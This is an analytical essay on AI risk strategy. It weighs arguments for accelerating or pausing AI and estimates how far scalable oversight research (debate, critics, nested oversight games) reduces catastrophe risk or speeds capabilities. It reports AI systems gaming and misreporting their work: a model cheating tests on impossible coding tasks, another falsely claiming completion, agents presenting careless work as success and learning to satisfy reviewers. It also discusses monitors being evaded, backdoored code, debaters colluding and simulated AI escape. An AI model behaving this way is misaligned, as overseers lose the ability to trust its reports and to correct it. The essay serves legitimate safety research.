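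Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 working paper concerns "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which defences speed up along with everything else. A capabilities team at a lab speeds up one technology, and safety work may not keep up. *AI acceleration*, a commentary subtitled "the solution to AI risk", therefore goes too far in using this work to argue for speed in AI. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and gains more from additional computing power. If so, even general growth favours unsafe AI. The Kuznets argument also requires somebody who can trade consumption for safety on society's behalf, and labs in a race are not well placed to do that.

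A narrower argument for earlier arrival remains. If advanced AI would end other dangers, getting it a year sooner avoids a year of them. With a non-AI extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, that lowers total extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and r is negative only if an extra year of preparation for AI would have lowered it by less.

### The case for people now alive

The strongest claims for speed come from Nick Bostrom, who also proposed differential technological development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now increases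 life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

As with Jones's cutoffs, the alternative here is never. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research, the best delay is

t* = (1/λ) · ln[p(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, λ is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the bracket comes to 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. When safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, an initial risk of 5 percent calls for no delay, 20 percent for about three years and 50 percent for about seven. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because there is little to wait for.

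By the same equations, at an initial risk of 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 1.9 percentage points. That threshold is probably too high. Bostrom gets his 40 years by assuming that 2.5 percent of people die every year, but 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people is about 0.8 percent a year. Using the present death rate lowers the threshold to about 0.55 points.

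In his more detailed models, the value of saving a day depends on the stage of development at which it is saved. Before superintelligence is possible, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once a superintelligent system exists, they can test it directly and use its help, so he expects rapid safety progress that later slows. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Saving a day early in development would then have a positive g, but cutting a day from the final pause could have a very negative one.

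The value of getting capabilities sooner depends heavily on whether one counts only people now alive. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the view that also counts future generations. He had written in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration, even though the critic thinks its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply defends the approach only as one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent under present circumstances.

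Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. An executive deciding when to launch may therefore prefer a date that is too early for everyone else.

### The overhang argument

The discussion so far has assumed that a day of delay now delays transformative AI by a day. Paul Christiano doubts this in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his 2023 defence of his early work on human feedback. He argues that if researchers hold back methods that make models useful, people underestimate the models for longer and invest less. When they notice their mistake, investment jumps, and progress is faster and more abrupt. Christiano would rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending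 that is already high has less room to jump. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of holding back these methods.

Bostrom describes a risk of formal pauses. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban on training, developers can make a very large jump in capabilities when the ban ends, and society will have had no practice with the systems in between.

The value of delaying capabilities depends on when the added and lost days fall. If holding back a method delays progress by ten days this year, but faster progress later cancels eight of them, dangerous systems arrive only two days later and the last stretch before them is eight days shorter. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen in that stretch, when researchers can study systems that are close to posing a risk. If a day there is worth three ordinary days of preparation, the world gains 10 ordinary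 days' worth of preparation and loses 24.

The argument is weaker if the slowdown also limits the buildup of resources, such as orders for chips. Releasing useful models can also start the rush it was supposed to prevent. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as an additional investment of about $10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano replied that the gap between what people believed and what models could do would have closed soon anyway. His argument also depends on such a gap, and it is much harder to claim in 2026 that investors have overlooked AI.

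### The calls to slow down

Häggström's essay names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a second accelerationist. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes placing outside evaluators in the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, as one would expect from the difference between private and social return, because a lab that slows down alone bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with others.

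Lab employees have raised alarms too. In September, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. In October, current and recently departed lab employees testified at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk. They know more than outsiders about what the systems can do, but that doesn't mean they know how much another month would improve safety.

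Amodei and Bostrom disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Bostrom also wants a pause late in AI development. He thinks the best kind is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking precautions, though he says any such lead is now a few months at most. They disagree mainly about whether that late stage is near. Amodei writes that the process of AI systems improving their successors "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, the labs may already be close to the point at which Bostrom would slow down.

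### The sign of g, and whose day it is

The different views can be compared by asking how much additional risk would make it a mistake to arrive a year sooner.

| Basis for the value of time | Arriving a year sooner is a loss if it adds more than |
|---|---|
| The assumed $27 billion a day | 0.3 percentage points |
| Jones, faster growth only (γ = 2) | 0.2 percentage points |
| Jones, faster growth and half the death rate (γ = 2) | 0.65 percentage points |
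| Bostrom, 20 percent initial risk, his death rate | 1.9 percentage points |
| Bostrom, 20 percent initial risk, present death rate | 0.55 percentage points |

These thresholds are closer together than the headline figures of 4.9, 29 and 97 percent, so most of the disagreement about g must be about r, the safety gained from a day of preparation. If the risk is 1 percent and a year's work would remove a tenth of it, arriving a year sooner adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, and g is positive in every row. At a risk of 20 percent, the same proportional progress would remove 2 points, and g is negative in every row. The smoothed version of Soares's toy model implies 5 points a year. Under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, r can be negative, which makes g positive whatever the ordinary benefits are, but for AI alone this requires other dangers to be worse than the lost preparation. The overhang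 argument affects how many days a slowdown really gains, and which days, but not these thresholds.

The formula uses the number of days by which the world gets a capability sooner, which can differ from the number of days a lab gains on its own schedule. Suppose three labs would reach some capability on days 100, 103 and 160. If the leader gains 11 days, the world has the capability 11 days sooner. If the second lab gains them instead, it gets there on day 92, and the world gains 8 days. If the third lab gains them, it gets there on day 149 and the world gains no days, although the lab's users may get a cheaper alternative sooner and its rivals may feel more pressure to hurry. A manager at either trailing lab who enters 11 days in the formula overstates the benefit of capabilities research if g is positive, and the harm if g is negative.

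## How much does scalable oversight research reduce risk?

In the worked example, 1,000 oversight researchers had to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.006 percentage points to do as much good as they would working on capabilities. Oversight experiments usually measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict on a set of test questions. They do not estimate how much the probability of catastrophe falls, and a large gain on such a test could accompany a large fall in risk or almost none.

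### The early experiments

In 2022 no AI system was broadly better than people, so researchers could not test oversight methods on a superhuman one. Samuel Bowman and his colleagues at Anthropic instead chose tasks that specialists could do but that laypeople and the models of the time could not do alone. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and questions about long texts under a time limit (QuALITY). With the model's help, they did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had done unaided.

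When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. A simple strategy could explain some of the success, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, so she scores 55% alone. If the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, she scores 76% by accepting its answer whenever she doesn't know the answer herself. She beats the model without catching any of its mistakes, and her advantage disappears once the model knows everything she knows.

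Debate experiments often used texts that only the debaters could read, so the judge depended on what they quoted. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, and often had the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate. Under consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges' accuracy fell as consultants improved. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of debate's benefit probably came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her check an argument.

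Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weak language models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, code and logic. They found smaller gains from debate over consultancy. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. This comparison is fairer because the consultant is never told to defend an answer it would have rejected. According to Recchia and colleagues, no protocol in either their study or Kenton's reliably beat open consultancy.

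The code critics in McAleese and colleagues (2024) come closer to everyday use, though tests with planted bugs cover only the kinds of bug someone thought to plant. OpenAI's earlier work on self-critique found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Greater capability therefore helps both the overseer and the system being overseen.

### Which side gains more from greater ability?

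Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set language models against each other in four games. One side oversees and the other tries to get past it. From the results of every pairing they gave each model a rating in each role, on the Elo scale used for chess players. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

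so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and they estimated how skill in each role rises with it.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
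| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues cite debate as having the highest success rate of the four games. Its lead is large, but largely because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge was less than two percentage points better than the coin. The success rates generally fall as the gap widens, and the rate for debate approaches 50%.

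The estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. More steps helped when overseers gained more from ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps in ability, and one step when the gap was large.

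How the results change with model capability may be more useful than the percentages. Debaters did not become better at misleading the judge as their general ability rose, while judges became better at judging. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding the working ones. If that is also true for stronger models, code review may remain more effective than the 10% suggests.

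Researchers told the models to deceive, and these models may behave differently from ones that became deceptive through training. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and pretending to escape in a story is much easier than escaping. So a 10% success rate in the game does not imply a 90% chance of catastrophe. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could eventually be used to estimate that chance, as other dangerous industries estimate theirs. American regulators, for instance, require a nuclear reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

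They also show how quickly repeated risks add up. If each new model brings a probability *p* of permanently losing control, and a new model arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

t½ = τ · ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

If a lab releases a new model every three months and each carries a 1% risk, the cumulative risk reaches 50% in about 17 years, compared with less than two years if each carries a 10% risk. Oversight that looks good in a single test can therefore be inadequate for a lab that keeps releasing stronger models.

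### Judges who know that the model is usually right

In many debate experiments, a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real supervisors, however, have often seen the model's answer, and they know that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested whether this knowledge makes people defer to the model when they should not.

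The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave them two-option questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. The model, a version of GPT-4, was known to answer 75% of them correctly, so a participant could score 75% by always agreeing with it. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the others went straight to the chat. The researchers also varied whether participants earned money for good answers.

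Reading both sets of arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. If a model is right three quarters of the time, a gain of 12 points on its mistakes would offset a loss of 4 points on its correct answers. A lab could reasonably accept that trade-off for safety checks, where a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm, even though an average score counts the two errors equally.

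In a second study, participants researched the model's long answers online, and half of them also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even when the answers were wrong. This raises a concern about any method that relies on giving the judge more material, because more time and information can strengthen her mistaken beliefs, especially if she looks mainly for confirmation.

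Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Pairs usually beat both when the person was the stronger partner and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for.

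### Debate as a source of training labels

Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers correctly, since a lab could use those labels as rewards in training. The stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a critic then said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to defend an assigned answer, so the critic could agree honestly. For comparison, the judge also saw answers with the stronger model's defence but no critic, a setup called open consultancy.

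The study used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program could check. Its metric, macro-F1, averages the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge who accepts everything does badly.

| Task | Stronger model and share solved alone | Judge and share solved alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
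| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. Still, a lab could test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

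Where debate worked, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right answers she rejected changed little. This is useful because accepting bad work trains the model to do more of it, which is worse than leaving some good work unrewarded.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, although they might if the lab trained the debaters to win. For now, the result supports brief, independent criticism more than elaborate debates. The tasks were also ones where a program can already supply the reward. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the same conditions predict success where no program can check the answer, which is where a lab would most need a better judge.

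### From a judge's score to a lower risk

Suppose that a new method really does make judges more accurate. Several other things have to be true before it prevents a catastrophe.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The judge gives more accurate verdicts | Measured, with mixed results |
| Training on those verdicts improves the model, even as it learns to exploit the judge's mistakes | Measured on some checkable tasks, assumed elsewhere |
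| The improvement carries over to work that nobody can check well | Mostly assumed |
| The lab uses the method and acts on the results | Assumed here |
| Other protections would have missed the same fault | Assumed, with some theoretical analysis |
| The fault would otherwise have led to a catastrophe | Assumed |

Training on better verdicts can work, as the Qwen Team's improved checks showed for code. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test overstates how much she helps in training. Suppose a model can take ten kinds of shortcut, all equally common at first, and the judge catches nine of them. She scores 90% on the test. Training then discourages those nine and rewards the tenth, until nearly every shortcut the model still takes is one she misses.

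The judge therefore needs an assurance that holds whatever the model does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks can provide one. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, for instance because the judge chooses at random which part to inspect. If every false report has errors in at least a tenth of its steps, a false report has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 random checks.

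The judge can also make a mistake at each check. If she wrongly fails a sound step 1% of the time, and one failed step is enough to reject a report, 29 checks reject about a quarter of true reports. And if a false report has only one bad step in a thousand, 29 checks miss it about 97% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds only if the task's structure ensures that mistakes are widespread enough to find. Zhang and colleagues simulated reviews with language models as judges and had no human participants. They cite an earlier experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People's judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

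The hardest step in the chain concerns work that people cannot check well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a model's behaviour after release. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, co-wrote the paper, which presents an argument rather than an experiment.

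People make mistakes on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. They could correct the mistake because their hypotheses were easy to test. But a lab that wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

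Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss, and some of the errors will be unlike any that people make. For example, an agent might name a test of scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. They report signs of the problem in current systems. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such lies now, but that becomes harder when there is no clear test of whether the work succeeded.

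Some of this could be measured with experiments that the paper proposes, which Clark lists in *Import AI 459*. In one, a team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, researchers have an agent continue a successful, completed project from partway through, then compare its work with what the real project did. Either experiment would provide better evidence about the third step than another accuracy score on programming problems.

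### Does the assistant already have to be safe?

Many oversight methods give the judge an AI assistant, but a judge who relies on an untrustworthy assistant may do worse than one who works alone. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The argument for safety is "this system is safe because the system we used as an assistant was safe", but nobody has shown how to build the first safe assistant.

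The post favors training AI systems only for simpler tasks that unaided humans feel able to judge. A commenter replied that the danger comes from a model's capability, whatever job its owner gives it. If labs are going to build very capable models anyway, people will want well-behaved AI systems that can do complicated work to help them cope. That is a reason to want safe assistants, but it does not show how to get the first one.

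The circularity itself has better answers. Recursive reward modelling starts with assistants whose work the judge can rate without help, and she can test a critic on planted bugs before she relies on it. Most people who discuss the question also think current models are too limited, or too well behaved, to be plotting against their supervisors. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a lab employee and the post's author, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, disagree about how well aligned today's systems are but agree that these systems are very unlikely to be scheming. If they are right, a current model may be an acceptable base case.

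Every step in the chain still has to preserve safety. Bowkis and colleagues say that the plan they examine needs a first agent that is not scheming, and that it relies on the hope of a small gap in ability at each later step. The probabilities multiply in nested oversight, so many small steps can add up to a large risk. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving safety, ten in a row have only about a 60% chance.

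Debate depends less on trusted assistants because it requires only that the two systems oppose each other. But Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, so debate replaces the assumption that the assistant is safe with the assumption that the debaters won't collude. The new assumption may be easier to satisfy, but someone still has to test it. The circularity objection is strongest when the judge can check neither the assistant's work nor the incentives behind it.

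### Protections that fail together

The post that raises the circularity objection also proposes a way to use AI help that avoids much of the problem. A lab could have one group of people review a system unaided and another group review it with AI assistance, then release the system only if both groups judge it safe. An untrustworthy assistant could then cause false alarms, but it could not get a dangerous system approved on its own. How much the assisted review reduces risk depends on whether the two groups miss the same dangers.

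Dung and Mai consider ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail in one case out of ten, so nine of the methods add no protection. Most real combinations lie between these extremes. If there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats every method, such as a model that can detect when people are testing it, the combined risk cannot fall below 5%, and adding an eleventh method with the same weakness does not change that.

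The same problem affects evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and gives it five tests. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes each test 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, five passes reduce the probability of danger to about one in 900,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five share a flaw that lets any model through, the probability is about one in 180, some 5,000 times higher. A lab that wrongly assumes the tests are independent can therefore badly underestimate the danger even if it reports every result correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine such evidence, and that AI researchers with the same training would make shared flaws a bigger problem.

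Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven broad ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these failures. For example, a lab's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety can make several good methods fail at once. But they also found considerable variation between methods, so a somewhat unreliable method can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the lab's other safeguards. A researcher can therefore compare projects by what each method would catch that those safeguards miss.

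Some of the best-known methods are also hard to combine with the way labs train models, and a method that a lab cannot use in training removes no risk, however well it does in experiments. Labs now give models most of their abilities by first training them on large amounts of text, and adjust their behaviour afterwards. According to Dung and Mai, debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Weak-to-strong training fits current practice more easily.

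### A rough estimate

To see how much the missing steps matter, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5% and that a third of it comes from faults that a better judge could in principle catch. Suppose also that a new method catches an additional quarter of those faults in tests. Three further assumptions are that half of this improvement survives training and harder tasks, that the lab uses the method and heeds it half the time, and that other protections would have missed half of the faults. The reduction in risk is

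s = 5% × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

That is almost nine times what the 1,000 oversight researchers needed to match capabilities work, assuming equal counterfactual shares. But if each of the last three fractions is a tenth instead of a half, s falls to about 0.0004 percentage points, or one fourteenth of what they needed. The experiments don't rule out either set of fractions. Both estimates are also for the whole method. If the team contributes only a tenth of it, the team's share falls slightly short of what was needed, even under the favourable assumptions.

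Only the quarter resembles what the experiments measure. Raising it to a half would double s, while raising one of the unmeasured fractions from a tenth to a half would multiply s by five. Projects that attack a method during training, try it on harder work, or compare its failures with those of other safeguards are therefore probably worth more than another demonstration that critics help with programming problems.

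The estimate leaves out any harm from misplaced confidence. Participants in Recchia's second study became more confident in wrong answers. A lab that did the same could release a model it would otherwise have held back, which could make s negative.

### Deliberate deception or poor work?

Researchers also disagree about which faults better oversight should target. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt says that the AI systems he works with often do careless work and present it as a success, especially when the work is hard to check. He does not think they are scheming. He worries that people will rely on such systems for the research meant to make later models safe, and that the systems could fail at it without anyone noticing in time.

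His experience with AI reviewers supports a limited case for oversight. By his own estimate, prompts and reviews tailored to the fault resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of a related one. He doubts that a general-purpose reviewer would have done as well. He also found that reviewers judged a project less accurately when the AI agent running it had already been using reviews to guide its work. The agent had apparently learned to satisfy reviewers in general.

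A commenter who works at a lab argued that the AI safety community puts too much into research on scheming relative to scalable oversight. Greenblatt only partly agreed. He thinks people have neglected making AI systems better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. But he thinks they have also neglected AI control, which tries to get safe work out of models that may be scheming, and the study of models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

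Greenblatt attributes perhaps a third of the risk to schemers that appear before AI systems make human researchers obsolete, and two thirds to what comes later. If an hour of work did equal good against either, his figures would favour the later problems. He still wants more of the present effort to go to early schemers, perhaps one and a half times as much relative to the rest, because he finds the later problems much harder to work on without also speeding up AI in general. A commenter thinks there is plenty to try, such as building training environments for AI systems that do safety research. Greenblatt doubts that environments like the commenter's example would help directly. If he is right, an additional researcher may achieve the least on the later problems, where most of the risk lies.

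## How much does scalable oversight research speed up capabilities?

Greenblatt thinks some of the most important safety problems are hard to work on without also speeding up AI in general, and this is true of much of scalable oversight. The worked example assumed that 1,000 oversight researchers bring capabilities forward by at most 3.7 days in a year, a figure that came from Christiano's guess about safety research as a whole.

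Oversight research can speed up capabilities in three ways. Most directly, a model that learns from better ratings may become more capable. Customers also pay more for a model they can rely on, and the lab can spend that money on chips and researchers. Finally, other developers can use published oversight methods to build stronger systems.

A lab can block one way that oversight research speeds up capabilities and leave another open. If it keeps a code critic secret and uses it only to check finished work, its models learn nothing from the critic and rivals cannot copy it, but customers may still notice that the software has fewer bugs.

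### Training where nobody has the answers

A better judge adds little when a lab trains a model on maths problems with known solutions, because the lab can check the answers against them. Essays, research plans and large programs have no answer key, so the quality of training depends on the judge. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, asks how to "fully elicit" what a model can do on such tasks, and names scalable oversight as one of two broad approaches. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he hopes that once RLHF starts to fail, AI help for the evaluators would let developers "continue to scale a bit further" with systems that are still sufficiently aligned. If a shortage of reliable judgement would otherwise hold up progress, scalable oversight research could speed up capabilities a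 great deal.

Capabilities researchers have run into the same shortage. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a free-form answer may have to meet so many unstated requirements that checking them all is impractical, which makes reinforcement learning hard to scale. They propose training against an adversarial critic, much like the opponent in a debate. In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built an AI checker that lets a model inspect and correct images while it reasons. Both teams aimed to improve model performance.

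Bowkis and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a safety perspective. They argue that AI agents can do alignment research safely only if labs train them to perform hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, and they consider scalable oversight a leading candidate for doing so. An agent that learned to plan safety experiments well would presumably plan other experiments better too. The spillover into capabilities is therefore likely to be largest on the tasks where people most need oversight.

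This route has probably become more important since Christiano made his guess in the early months of ChatGPT. The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's difficulties pointed to slowing progress across the industry, and that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to overcome those difficulties. A better reward signal becomes more valuable as progress depends more on reinforcement learning.

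### What two oversight datasets measure

The best-known evidence that oversight research is capabilities research comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which argues that many supposed tests of safety measure general ability. The title refers to the way a lab can train a bigger model and present its higher score on such a test as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as MMLU and a set of school maths problems. They arranged the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. Each model's position along it is its capabilities score:

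capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on a safety test, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in ability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on the safety test, the correlation is 0.8, which they would write as 80%. They also compared the safety results with the computing power used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

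| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY in oversight experiments. The GPQA paper says that the benchmark's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their 71% figure allows a closer comparison, since it implies that a typical test among the 12 correlates with the capabilities score at about 84%, the square root of 0.71. GPQA's correlation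 is a little lower than that and QuALITY's is a little higher, so both behave like ordinary tests of ability.

AI companies now use GPQA to measure model capabilities. The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* reports that an OpenAI manager cited GPQA scores as evidence of how far models had come. GPT-4 scored 39%, human experts score about 70%, and GPT-5.2 scored 92%, according to OpenAI.

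Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of raising general ability, but the correlations cannot establish that. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary rise together because both rise with age, but teaching a child new words does not make her taller. Similarly, bigger models do better on GPQA and on most other tests, but this is little evidence of how a debate protocol affects any one model.

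Oversight experiments often leave the model unchanged. Experimenters use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because they know the answers and the judge does not. If debate raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the debaters know no more science than before. The experiment speeds up capabilities only if a lab trains a model on the judge's verdicts or sells debate as a way to get better answers.

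The paper's treatment of calibration, a model's ability to express the right degree of confidence, supports this distinction. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, so it is misleading for comparing calibration between models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare two techniques on the same model. By the same reasoning, GPQA can measure the quality of supervision when the model stays fixed and only the judge's procedure changes.

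They are still right that outsiders can't tell from a higher GPQA score whether a lab supervises its models better, and that a lab could easily present the score as evidence that it does. To measure the spillover, researchers would have to train two copies of one model with equal computing power, one on ordinary ratings and one on ratings made with an oversight method, and compare them on general tests.

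### Experiments that change the model

An experiment with weak critics comes fairly close. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered a question, read a smaller model's comment on the answer and then revised its answer. The smaller model didn't need to know the solution, and its comment could be as vague as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

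The table shows the larger model's scores before any further training. In the three right-hand columns, a question counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right.

| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic | 16 attempts, worst critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
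| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% | Not tested |

There were only 60 maths problems, so a gain of 3.3 points means two more solved. For the last column, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it for every attempt. These critiques eliminated the gain on science questions. On instructions, nearly four fifths of the gain remained. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second try, which the larger model working alone did not get.

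Jin and colleagues then trained a model to answer without a critic as it would have answered with one. Its average score on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still 68.7% at the end of training. For science, they trained a different, smaller pair of models on 129 questions and tested it on 121 others. The score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%, which is about one more right answer than at the start. The peak overstates the method's benefit because the researchers found it by looking at the same 121 questions.

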